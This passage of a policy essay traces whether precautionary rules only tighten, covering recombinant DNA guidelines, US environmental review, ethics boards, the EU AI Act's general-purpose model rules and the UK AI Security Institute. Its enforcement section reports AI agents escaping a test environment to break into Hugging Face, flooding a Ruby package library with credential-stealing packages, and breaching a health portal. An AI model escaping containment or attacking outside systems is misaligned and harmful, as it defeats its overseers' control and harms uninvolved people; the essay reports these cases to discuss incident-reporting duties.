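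Berg later chaired a committee that in July 1974 asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one type gave bacteria a resistance gene that their species did not already have. The other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and exchange. Scientists observed the pause even though many disliked it.

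About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA research should resume with safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) said that protection "should be greater at the beginning" and should change as assessments of the risk changed. The scientists still wanted to defer a few experiments, such as copying toxin genes.

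The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976. Talbot explains in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that they assigned each type of experiment to one of four levels of physical containment. The lowest, P1, was an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory. At P4, scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. Some experiments also required bacteria altered to die outside the laboratory, for instance by being made sensitive to sunlight.

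### Two and a half frozen years

The NIH said it would revise the guidelines often but forgot to include a procedure for doing so. Fredrickson, its director at the time, admitted in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had not consulted enough specialists in infection, who knew how unlikely it was that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, could cause an epidemic. Even so, the rules stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years.

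Another precautionary law, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), contributed to the delay by requiring the NIH to publish an environmental impact statement on its own safety rules. The NIH finished the statement in October 1977. Meanwhile, opponents had filed two lawsuits, one to stop all recombinant DNA research and the other to block an experiment designed to find out whether the research was dangerous. In March 1978 a judge refused to block the experiment.

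After two published drafts and two public hearings, the NIH issued revised guidelines in December 1978. They lowered the required containment for most experiments and exempted the safest ones. They also let anyone propose a change, which an advisory committee would debate and vote on in public before an NIH official decided. From then on, the NIH amended the guidelines about every three months. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) records that the NIH relaxed containment for the *E. coli* strain K-12 in January 1980 and exempted K-12 research in July 1981.

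In 1981 the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed turning the NIH's rules on recombinant DNA research into a voluntary code. The NIH committee voted 17 to 3 for a simpler version that remained compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. But *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that by 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and good high schools were teaching them.

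### What released them

Recombinant DNA is one of the few clear tests of the ratchet claim, because the evidence of danger collapsed while the rules were still in force. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, specialists agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn *E. coli* K-12 into a dangerous germ. Time's *Doomsday* described plans to test the danger directly, through "worst case" experiments with tumour viruses in a sealed trailer behind barbed wire. In one such test, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into K-12 and found the bacteria far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. They published in 1979, after the first big revision of the rules, so that revision relied more on expert judgement than on their results.

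It also helped that the rules were never written into law. Members of Congress introduced at least a dozen bills to regulate the research, and none passed. Fredrickson's staff drafted the first and most modest bill, which would have been temporary, but the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says that more ambitious proposals quickly replaced it. If one of those had become law, the NIH might have needed Congress's permission to exempt K-12.

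But guidelines can also go unrevised. The NIH rules had the same legal form before and after 1979, yet officials hardly changed them before then and changed them constantly afterwards. The revision procedure therefore probably mattered more than the lack of a statute, although by 1979 there was also more evidence and less public alarm. OECD's *The PP and innovation* recommends a similar approach to precaution in general, in which regulators introduce a technology gradually and regularly update the rules based on what they learn.

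The experts on the committee also had different incentives from the blame-averse officials Crawford described, because many of them wanted to do the experiments themselves. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff thought it a conflict of interest for the NIH to regulate research that it funded. The scientists were still credible when they asked for looser rules, because some of them had called for the pause. Baltimore had served on Berg's committee in 1974, so it was hard to accuse him in 1981 of not caring about safety.

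In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg doubted that the same approach would work for later disputes, such as those about embryonic stem cells and genetically modified crops. In 1975 scientists had raised the alarm themselves and settled the matter before a permanent opposition formed. Later disputes involved more commercial self-interest and deeper ethical disagreement. AI resembles the 1975 case in that some of the loudest warnings come from people who build the technology, but those people have far more money at stake than Berg's colleagues did.

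K-12 was also the same organism in 1981 as in 1976, so each year of safe experiments was evidence about the next. AI developers, by contrast, release a more capable model every few months, and a reassuring test of one model is weaker evidence about its successor. Rules with a good revision procedure might therefore loosen quickly for older models but not at all for the newest.

Some restrictions remained even in this case. Berg and Singer complained in 1995 that regulators still demanded more of genetically engineered plants than of conventionally bred ones, whose genetic changes are less well understood. The NIH committee's mission also expanded as the rules loosened. In the 1980s it began reviewing proposals for human gene therapy, and the NIH did not end those reviews until 2019.

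### Environmental review

NEPA, which held up the NIH, is one of Crawford's examples. Congress passed it in 1969 to make federal agencies study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. According to the history he relied on, the first impact statements were fewer than ten typewritten pages. Opponents of projects then sued agencies for leaving things out, and agencies wrote longer statements to protect themselves. Statements completed between 2013 and 2017 averaged 586 pages, with appendices averaging another 1,037.

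Since Crawford wrote his essay in 2023, both Congress and the Supreme Court have cut back the process. That June, as part of a deal to raise the federal debt ceiling, Congress limited most impact statements to 150 pages and two years. The page limit doesn't count appendices, so agencies can comply partly by moving text there.

The Supreme Court went further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. Officials had written more than 3,600 pages about it, but an appeals court ruled that they should have said more about the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling without a dissent. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a "legislative acorn" had grown into a "judicial oak". The Court told judges to defer to agencies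 on how much detail is enough, and it said agencies don't have to study the effects of separate projects.

His description supports Crawford's account of how NEPA grew, since judges had done most of the tightening without any new statute. It also shows why this kind of growth is reversible, since a higher court can reject many lower-court precedents at once. The loosening may not last, though. The Supreme Court had already told lower courts to stop inventing extra procedures for agencies in a 1978 case about the Vermont Yankee nuclear plant, and impact statements kept growing.

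The pressure to loosen the rules came from their costs, not from any discovery that the environment was less fragile than Congress thought in 1969. By the 2020s, those costs fell on builders of wind farms and power lines as well as pipelines, so politicians in both parties had reasons to want faster environmental reviews.

### Research ethics boards

American universities must have a board approve most research on human subjects. In Crawford's account, these boards worked reasonably well for almost 25 years, until a volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins in 1998. Officials then shut down research there and at other universities, and frightened institutions hired administrators to make sure it never happened again.

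The date is wrong, and the error affects the argument. The volunteer, Ellen Roche, died in June 2001. Officials had already suspended research at Duke University in 1999, after government inspectors warned in a 1998 report that the boards were overworked and reviewed too much too quickly. The crackdown therefore began with an audit, rather than the disaster in Crawford's version, and her death intensified it.

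Federal officials proposed lighter rules in 2011 and issued them in 2017. The new version of the Common Rule, which more than a dozen agencies share, is called the 2018 requirements, although most institutions did not have to follow it until January 2019. It exempts more low-risk work, such as brief, harmless behavioural experiments on consenting adults, and ends compulsory yearly reviews for many other studies. Officials also dropped a plan to tighten the rules by requiring consent for research on anonymous leftover blood and tissue.

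This reversal was modest, because a university may still review a study that the rule exempts, and the administrators Crawford described have little reason to stop. As with ALARA, practice can remain strict after a rule's wording is relaxed.

### How long people waited

The table shows the time from when rules became strict to when they were first substantially loosened. The starting dates for ethics boards and environmental review are approximate, because those rules tightened through enforcement and lawsuits.

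| Rules | Became strict | First substantial loosening | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1976 | January 1979 | 2.5 years |
| Research ethics boards | 1998–2001 | January 2019 | About 20 years |
| Drug approval | 1962 | 1992, with faster review | 30 years |
| Environmental review | Early 1970s | 2023 | About 50 years |
| ALARA | 1975 | 2026, if the NRC completes its retreat | 51 years |

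The shortest wait also caused fairly little disruption, and the rules redirected the research more than they stopped it. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to fly to a British military laboratory to find the containment the rules required. A rival group working with the company Genentech used synthetic DNA, which faced lighter restrictions, and got bacteria to make human insulin that same year.

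The longer waits probably did far more harm, but the estimates are poor. Impact statements finished in 2020 had taken an average of 4.8 years, but projects would have spent some of that time on design, funding and other permits anyway. For ethics boards, Crawford quoted a guess by the blogger Scott Alexander that they cause 10,000 to 100,000 deaths a year by delaying better treatments. The tenfold range shows how uncertain the figure is. Even the low end would mean 200,000 deaths over twenty years, so strict rules can do enormous harm even if they are eventually loosened.

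### The law that came late

A commenter on Crawford's essay asked why software had escaped the ratchet. The commenter said a company faced no consequences for selling an internet-connected fridge that any thirteen-year-old could hijack. They suggested that a law could require software to be "reasonably secure", but believed that no country had passed one.

California had passed a similar law in 2018 that required makers of connected devices to include reasonable security features. The European Union went much further with the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must design products securely, fix vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years, and warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. The law scheduled the reporting duty to start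 in September 2026 and most of the other duties to start in December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

So software is no longer an example of an industry that legislators left alone, but it is still a good example of delayed regulation. The Morris worm, a self-copying program, disabled thousands of computers in 1988, and the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals in 2017. The commenter guessed that legislators held back because no attack had caused a shocking, clearly attributable death. That guess fits the argument that identifiable victims drive regulation. The history of software also suggests that an industry which avoids a mild early law may later face a broad one. Most of the European law's duties haven't yet begun, so it is not known whether the law will tighten.

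### The cases nobody picks

Critics usually choose examples from the top left of this table.

| | Rules later tightened | Rules later loosened or stayed light |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution adopted early | Drug approval, environmental review until 2023 | Recombinant DNA |
| No early precaution | Software security | Conventionally bred crops |

The table leaves out rules that never change, which make up most American federal regulations according to the Deloitte count cited earlier. A rule that loosens on schedule also attracts little attention, because the people it used to restrict stop complaining.

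Suppose officials adopt 100 precautionary rules, and over thirty years 30 tighten, 20 loosen and 50 stay the same. If writers describe 15 of the rules that tightened but only 2 of those that loosened, their readers will know of 17 changes, 88 percent of them towards strictness. Across all 50 changes the figure is 60 percent, and only 30 percent of the rules tightened. The recombinant DNA example is biased in the opposite direction, because people who want to show that strict rules can loosen choose it for its outcome.

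A fair sample would start with a list of rules chosen without regard to what happened to them later, such as every restriction American officials placed on a new technology in the 1970s before anyone had proved harm. The list would have to include guidelines as well as statutes, or it would miss the NIH rules. Researchers would follow each rule for the same number of years, score its stringency and scope separately, and record how the evidence of danger changed.

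They would also need examples of technologies for which legislators considered precautionary rules and rejected them. If those technologies were regulated just as strictly thirty years later, an early precautionary law would not have caused the strictness, and blocking it would only have delayed strict rules for the industry.

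## How the EU's general-purpose AI rules grew and were cut

The European Commission's first draft of the EU AI Act, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose AI. The law that entered into force in August 2024 has a chapter on it, Articles 51 to 56. The addition looks like a ratchet at work before the law existed, though negotiators also dropped or weakened most of the duties Parliament had wanted to impose on these models.

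The Commission proposes EU laws. The Council, which represents the member governments, and the elected Parliament each adopt a position and then negotiate a joint text. A different government chairs the Council every six months, and several redrafted the AI rules during their turn.

### From exclusion to a full chapter

The Commission's draft sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. Software sold for screening job applicants, for example, was high-risk because of that use. A model that can write a letter, a poem or a computer program has no single purpose, so it didn't fit this scheme. Such models already existed before the draft, and the think tank Open Future's chronology of the law, *AI Act and Open Source*, includes OpenAI's earlier announcement of a "general-purpose" text interface.

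In November 2021 the Slovenian government, which then chaired the Council, made the exclusion explicit. Under its draft, quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), selling a general-purpose system would not in itself "trigger any of the requirements or obligations" of the law. Instead, anyone who used the system for a high-risk purpose would have to comply. The law professor Lilian Edwards objected that such users almost certainly could not inspect the training data or make the developer change the model.

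The French government reversed the exclusion in May 2022, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). Developers of any general-purpose system that might be used for a high-risk purpose would have had to meet some of the high-risk requirements themselves, such as risk management and data quality.

That September the Czech government softened the French text. Under the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the requirements would apply only after the Commission had assessed their impact and written a separate act adapting them to general-purpose systems. A developer could also avoid them by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, if it did so in good faith. Bitkom (2022), a German digital industry association, disliked even this version because it let officials settle the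 central question after legislators had finished. The Council adopted the Czech wording as its position on 6 December 2022.

The European Parliament went much further in June 2023. Article 28b of its position covered all foundation models, including open-source ones, and the position defined these as models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Before release, a developer would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It would also have had to check its data for bias, test the model with independent experts, limit energy use, run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database. Developers of generative models would have had three further duties, including safeguards against illegal content.

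France, Germany and Italy resisted, proposing in a joint paper in November 2023 that developers follow codes of conduct and publish model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits, with no penalties at first. Spain, which then chaired the Council, offered a compromise on 28 November in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The compromise divided general-purpose models into two tiers and reserved the heaviest duties for those posing "systemic risk". A model would enter the upper tier if it had at least 10,000 business users in the EU or if training it took more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs.

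| Stage | Who the text covered | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | AI systems with a specific purpose | None specific to general-purpose AI |
| Slovenian draft, November 2021 | Companies that put general-purpose AI to a high-risk use | None for the original developer |
| French draft, May 2022 | Developers of general-purpose systems that might have high-risk uses | Some of the high-risk requirements |
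| Council position, December 2022 | The same developers, unless they ruled out high-risk uses | High-risk requirements, once the Commission had adapted them |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Developers of all foundation models | Seven duties, plus three for generative models |
| French, German and Italian paper, November 2023 | Developers of foundation models | Codes of conduct and model cards |
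| Spanish draft, 28 November 2023 | Developers of all general-purpose models, with an upper tier above 10^26 FLOP or 10,000 business users | All: evaluation, documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary, marking of AI content. Upper tier: risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| Final Act, 2024 | Developers of all general-purpose models, with systemic risk presumed above 10^25 FLOP and partial exemptions for open source | All: documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary. Upper tier: evaluation, adversarial testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |

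### What negotiators cut

Negotiators both expanded and cut the rules in the last week of bargaining. The Spanish draft of 28 November required every developer of a general-purpose model to evaluate it. The text of 6 December, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), kept that duty only for the upper tier, moved the duty to mark AI-generated content into a different article, and exempted most open-source models from the documentation duties.

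But the upper tier grew and its duties became heavier. The threshold fell from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. If leading developers quadruple their training compute every year, they reach the lower threshold about 20 months sooner. Developers in this tier now also had to carry out adversarial testing, attacking their models to find weaknesses. The definition of systemic risk expanded to mention fundamental rights, and an explanatory note listed dangers ranging from biological weapons and self-replicating models to disinformation and discrimination.

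Crossing the threshold creates only a presumption. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can classify a smaller model as systemic if it is capable enough. (The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.)

Only two of the ten duties in Parliament's Article 28b still apply to every commercial general-purpose model in roughly the form Parliament proposed. One is to provide technical documentation. The other is to summarize training data, which negotiators broadened from copyrighted material to all training content. Energy use became an item in the documentation, while risk reduction and safety testing now apply only to the upper tier of models. Negotiators dropped the duties to register every model, run a quality management system and build in safeguards against illegal content from the model rules.

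The final Act also left out the Council's main proposal, which would have required developers of general-purpose systems to meet the high-risk requirements merely because a customer might use the system for something risky.

### Why the rules grew

ChatGPT does not appear to have caused the growth. General-purpose AI entered the text in the French draft, six months before OpenAI released the chatbot on 30 November 2022. The Council adopted its position six days after the release, but it used the September wording, as Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* confirms. Parliament's legal affairs committee had also proposed a few duties before the release.

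In April 2022, Parliament's two lead negotiators published a draft that contained nothing on general-purpose AI. Fourteen months later, Parliament voted for ten duties, and ChatGPT helps to explain the change. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that legislators added the section on models in the wake of ChatGPT. That is right about the separate rules for models, but legislators were already planning to cover general-purpose systems.

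Bargaining best explains the final text. The Council wanted to regulate systems and Parliament wanted to regulate models, so the Spanish presidency merged the two approaches and assured governments that the result contained "only very limited obligations". France, Germany and Italy wanted self-regulation. The text imposes binding rules instead, but developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. France thought the FLOP threshold too low and the training summary too broad, but dropped both objections shortly before governments approved the deal.

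Bargaining can also create duties that neither side had asked for. Parliament wanted a summary of copyrighted training data, and the Council's position did not address copyright in general-purpose AI. Yet the Spanish draft required every developer to adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law, and the final Act kept that requirement.

The ratchet explanation fits this history worst. A complete ratchet would have kept every duty that appeared in a draft, but some were cut. Changes to the drafts also can't show that rules tighten after taking effect, because the drafts weren't yet law.

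A weaker version is more plausible, because the Commission's proposal gave campaigners a bill to amend. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, argued in 2022 that the Act should cover general-purpose systems by default because they spread much faster than the EU can pass new laws. Adding an article to an existing bill was easier than starting a new one, which is similar to Volokh's example of the street cameras. Software industry associations complained that covering general-purpose AI was a "fundamental departure" from the bill's original objective. They had a point, since the upper tier depends on a model's capabilities, not its use. But without the AI Act, the EU might have passed a separate law on models after ChatGPT, and nobody can tell whether it would have been milder.

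### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties for general-purpose models are short and abstract. For example, a developer in the upper tier must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but the Act doesn't say how. Independent experts therefore wrote a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show compliance, while others must show it another way.

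The Code has one commitment on transparency, one on copyright and ten on safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the upper tier, which the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* put at 5 to 15 companies worldwide. These companies commit to testing for four named dangers: loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

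OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code. Meta refused to sign and said that some of the Code's measures went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the copyright provisions in particular.

The Act itself requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for respecting opt-outs. Under a 2019 directive, the owner of a text or picture can forbid companies to copy it for data mining. The Code turns this into five measures:

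| What a signatory must do | Basis in the Act |
|---|---|
| Write and apply a copyright policy | The Act requires this |
| Obey machine-readable opt-outs, such as instructions to web crawlers | The Act requires this |
| Not bypass paywalls, and avoid websites known for piracy | Follows from copyright law, since the data-mining exception covers only works a company can lawfully access |
| Take steps to stop a model from reproducing protected works | Arguable, because the Act speaks of copyright law in general but names only opt-outs |
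| Give copyright owners a contact point for complaints | A practical addition that the Act doesn't mention |

Most of the chapter therefore follows from the Act, though the last two measures stretch the Act a little. If scope creep occurred, most of it happened in 2023, when negotiators put a copyright duty into a law about health, safety and fundamental rights. The December 2023 text includes a recital saying that any company selling a model in the EU should follow this duty wherever it trained the model. An American developer that trains in Texas, under American copyright law, must therefore respect European opt-outs if it wants European customers. The stated reason was fairness between competitors, which has little to do with safety.

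The Code itself shrank during drafting. Three drafts appeared between November 2024 and March 2025. The drafting principles included simpler options for small companies and measures proportionate to the risk (IEU Monitoring, 2024). Under the first draft, companies would check the copyright status of datasets they got from others. Under the third, they would only make reasonable efforts to find out whether the supplier had obeyed opt-outs, and the final Code dropped the measure. The first draft also treated large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk that every signatory should assess, but the third moved it to a list of risks to consider. Several members of Parliament who had worked on the Act protested.

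The number of safety commitments fell from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final Code, but part of that drop came from merging commitments rather than cutting them. The Code also adds detail to the Act. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while the Code sets a five-day deadline for the first report of a serious cybersecurity breach. This is stricter on paper, though a developer may prefer a clear deadline to guessing what counts as undue delay.

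Bird & Bird's *AI Act* (2025) reported that Poland, then chairing the Council, had proposed postponing the rules for general-purpose models if the Code wasn't ready in time. The Code was more than two months late, but the rules still took effect on 2 August 2025. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines narrowing who had to comply. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Most companies that adapt a large model for their own customers use far less compute than that.

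### The Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the EU's first big amendment of the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun. It postpones the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review, it also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

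The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which contains the text that negotiators agreed in May, justifies the delay on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, so compliance would cost more than legislators had expected. The Act had required companies to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but the Omnibus requires only measures to support that understanding. It also narrows the definition of a safety component so that, for instance, software that only makes a machine more convenient won't count as high-risk. The Commission will also be able to limit duties that product laws already cover.

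The new bans were added to the same text because "nudification" apps, which make realistic naked pictures of real people, had spread since 2024. Legislators drafted them fairly narrowly. The ban on intimate imagery covers realistic depictions of identifiable people who haven't consented, and it excludes cartoons and most medical uses. But a provider can break either ban unintentionally if its system foreseeably produces such material and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the agreed text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk. As with ALARA, the duty can become stricter as filters improve, even if the law isn't amended.

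It is hard to say whether the bans are scope creep. They weren't on the original list of banned practices, and they were added through a bill that the Commission had proposed to simplify the law. But protecting fundamental rights was always one of the Act's purposes, and the Act requires the Commission to keep the list under review. Almost any new harm fits a purpose that broad, so critics can seldom prove that an addition falls outside it.

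The Omnibus is a limited counterexample to the ratchet claim. EU legislators loosened a precautionary law less than two years after it entered into force, much sooner than American legislators loosened their rules on environmental review or drugs. But they mostly postponed the high-risk duties rather than repealing them, and companies had never had to follow them.

The Omnibus appears to have left the core duties for general-purpose models alone. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* lists amendments on AI literacy, conformity assessment, test environments and high-risk systems, but none on the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Three other changes still affect companies that make these models:

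- The new bans can apply to a general-purpose image generator, so its provider may need stronger safeguards.
- Developers of any AI model may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias.
- Providers of existing generative systems get extra time to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Commission wanted to give them until February 2027 and Parliament until November 2026.

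Negotiators also discussed who should supervise a product when one company makes both the product and the model inside it. The Council of the EU (2026) listed the division of work between national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for models, among the points still open in April. Giving the AI Office more of this work would change who enforces the rules without adding to a developer's duties for the model itself.

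### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose AI models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, test models and order a recall. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

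The public evidence so far concerns incident reports more than penalties. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office, but the Institute for Law & AI argues that the text of the Act may not have required a report. It says legislators wrote the definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems and didn't adapt it when they added the rules on models. The definition covers death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The attack caused no physical damage, and "property" seems to mean physical objects.

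The Commission had filled this gap in its guidelines, which treat a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident, as does the Code. Neither binds the courts, and a developer could still dispute whether the duty covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. The Act may also cover only models on the EU market, and the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that July, was also involved, which made the duty to report clearer.

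OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded a public library of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some designed to steal passwords and other credentials. It hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. In these cases the rules look too narrow for their purpose, the opposite of the accelerationists' complaint.

The gaps are also creating pressure to widen the rules. The Institute for Law & AI wants the AI Office to clarify that the duty covers attacks by models and near misses that reveal a greater danger. It also wants developers to report incidents involving purely internal models if they have substantial effects in the EU, though it is unsure whether the Act allows this. These changes would respond to new evidence of danger, so they would be weak evidence of a ratchet. But the Commission could make some of them by amending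 its guidelines, without a vote in Parliament. Developers would then face a wider duty unless one of them persuaded a court to reject the Commission's reading.

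## Whether AI safety institutes widened their mandates

In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* (Hyperdimensional, 2024), Dean Ball asked readers to imagine taking a job at the Frontier Model Division, the office SB 1047 proposed to guard against AI catastrophes. His story is about mission creep, in which an agency's work spreads beyond the harms that legislators created it to prevent.

In the story, no catastrophe happens. The staff can't approve or refuse models, so they mostly file the safety certificates that AI companies send them. Meanwhile, parents start teaching their children at home with AI, or move them to private schools that use it to cut costs. Public schools lose pupils and lay off staff, and California's powerful teachers' unions raise the alarm.

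The Division has no authority over education, but it regulates the models these families use. Legislators and unions ask its staff whether the models are biased and whether they follow the state curriculum. An official who is worried about the Division's budget reviews a developer's safety certificate already on file and decides that it no longer convinces her. She demands the company's internal records and perhaps helps to bring a lawsuit. In the next session, grateful legislators give the Division more staff and wider powers.

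Ball used schools only as an example and invited readers to substitute any well-connected group that AI might threaten. He stated the first two assumptions in the table, but his story also depends on the other three.

| Assumption | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Within 10 to 20 years, AI will threaten groups with political influence | Unions and professional bodies bring their complaints to the agency |
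| Those groups can put pressure on regulators, directly or through politicians | The agency's new subjects match the groups' interests |
| The catastrophic risks don't appear | The agency takes on most new subjects in quiet periods |
| Officials with little to do will look for ways to prove their worth | The officials start the new work themselves |
| The agency's legal powers are vague enough to serve other purposes | It uses safety paperwork against ordinary uses of AI |

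The draft bill would have made the last step easier. Its $100 million threshold applied to new models, but the threshold for fine-tuned versions of them, which are trained further for a particular use, was an amount of computing power that the Division could change. Ball saw nothing to stop the Division from choosing a figure that covered almost any model used in schools or law firms.

One reader shared these worries but thought a small agency might still be the lesser evil. If a teacher used AI to hide the abuse of pupils, the reader argued, an existing agency would stretch its mandate a little to look useful. Without an agency, politicians would write a new law in a panic, and it would probably be broader and worse. Ball called this concern reasonable but thought there were cheaper ways to prepare for a scandal than a permanent agency. He told another reader in Hyperdimensional's comments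 that he would leave narrow interventions to the state's attorney general, who has other work to do.

Another reader pointed out that the opposite could also happen, because technology companies have lobbyists too and could make sure the Division did nothing. Ball agreed that this was quite likely, since the companies would be paying its staff, but he considered it just as serious a problem. His concession makes the story less predictive, because an agency that both unions and AI companies can influence might either expand or become inactive.

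Legislators removed the Division from SB 1047 before they passed the bill, and New York's new AI office has barely started work, so the AI safety institutes are the closest comparison available. They are small, specialised and new, as the Division would have been, but almost none of them can compel a company to do anything. Their record is therefore evidence on Ball's predictions about how officials and politicians choose what an agency works on, but not on his prediction about the misuse of legal powers.

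### Britain

The British institute began with a narrower mandate than its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government announced the Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million and gave it three jobs: researching the safety of advanced AI, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's AI industry. In November 2023 ministers turned the Taskforce's research team into the AI Safety Institute and left the other two jobs with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

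The remaining job was still very broad. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. It would test models for four things:

- whether they could help people commit cybercrime or make weapons
- whether they could harm society, for instance through bias, discrimination or damage to democracy
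- whether users could get around their safeguards
- whether they could escape human control

The government expected this list to grow with the institute, and it defined AI safety to include social and economic harms as well as physical ones. But it said the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions.

The institute's open-ended mission and elastic definition of harm made it a good candidate for mission creep. Fifteen months later, on 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in a new Labour government, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that the institute would not focus on bias, which had been one of its subjects, or on freedom of speech. The institute also gained a new team, working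 with the Home Office, to study criminal misuse, including fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and he told the UK Parliament in a statement that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which promised tests for biased outputs and systemic discrimination. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias.

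Outsiders disagreed about how the UK institute's mandate had changed. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that the government had explicitly removed bias from the institute's scope. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) described a turn towards defence. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) calls the change a "broader mandate". All three descriptions are partly right, because the institute lost one subject and gained another.

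The criminal misuse team is the best British example of mission creep, but an imperfect one. The 2023 paper mentioned cybercrime but not fraud or child abuse images, which are both very different from the possible catastrophes that led Rishi Sunak's government to create the institute. But the government had never limited the institute to catastrophes, and officials don't appear to have started this work to keep themselves busy. Kyle wrote in his letter that he had "launched" the team himself and had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models wherever they came from. Ministers often present their officials' ideas as their own, though, so somebody at the institute may have suggested the team.

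Most of the institute's later growth has been more work on the same risks. An early count by the AI Security Institute gave just over 30 technical staff. By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute had more than 100, along with £66 million a year and over £15 million to give out in grants. Its research areas included cyberattacks, safeguards and ways of controlling models that don't behave as intended. It also still studied how AI could influence people's views and how society could become more resilient to AI, so some of the social research of 2023 had survived the change of name. (In February 2026 it began a project on voice security with ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices.)

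In July 2026, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the prime minister broke up the science department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which is closer to the centre of power. That October, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that the institute would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department on ways to contain AI agents that attack other people's systems. Loss of control had been on the 2023 list, but this kind of work on it was new. The plan followed several cases in which AI models had hacked real organisations during tests.

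The government promised the institute another £120 million on 24 October, The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The same package included £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, even though the institute already tests whether models can help people make biological weapons. So the government did not add every related task to the institute, even when money was available and ministers were worried.

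### Whether Britain's institute will lead to a regulator
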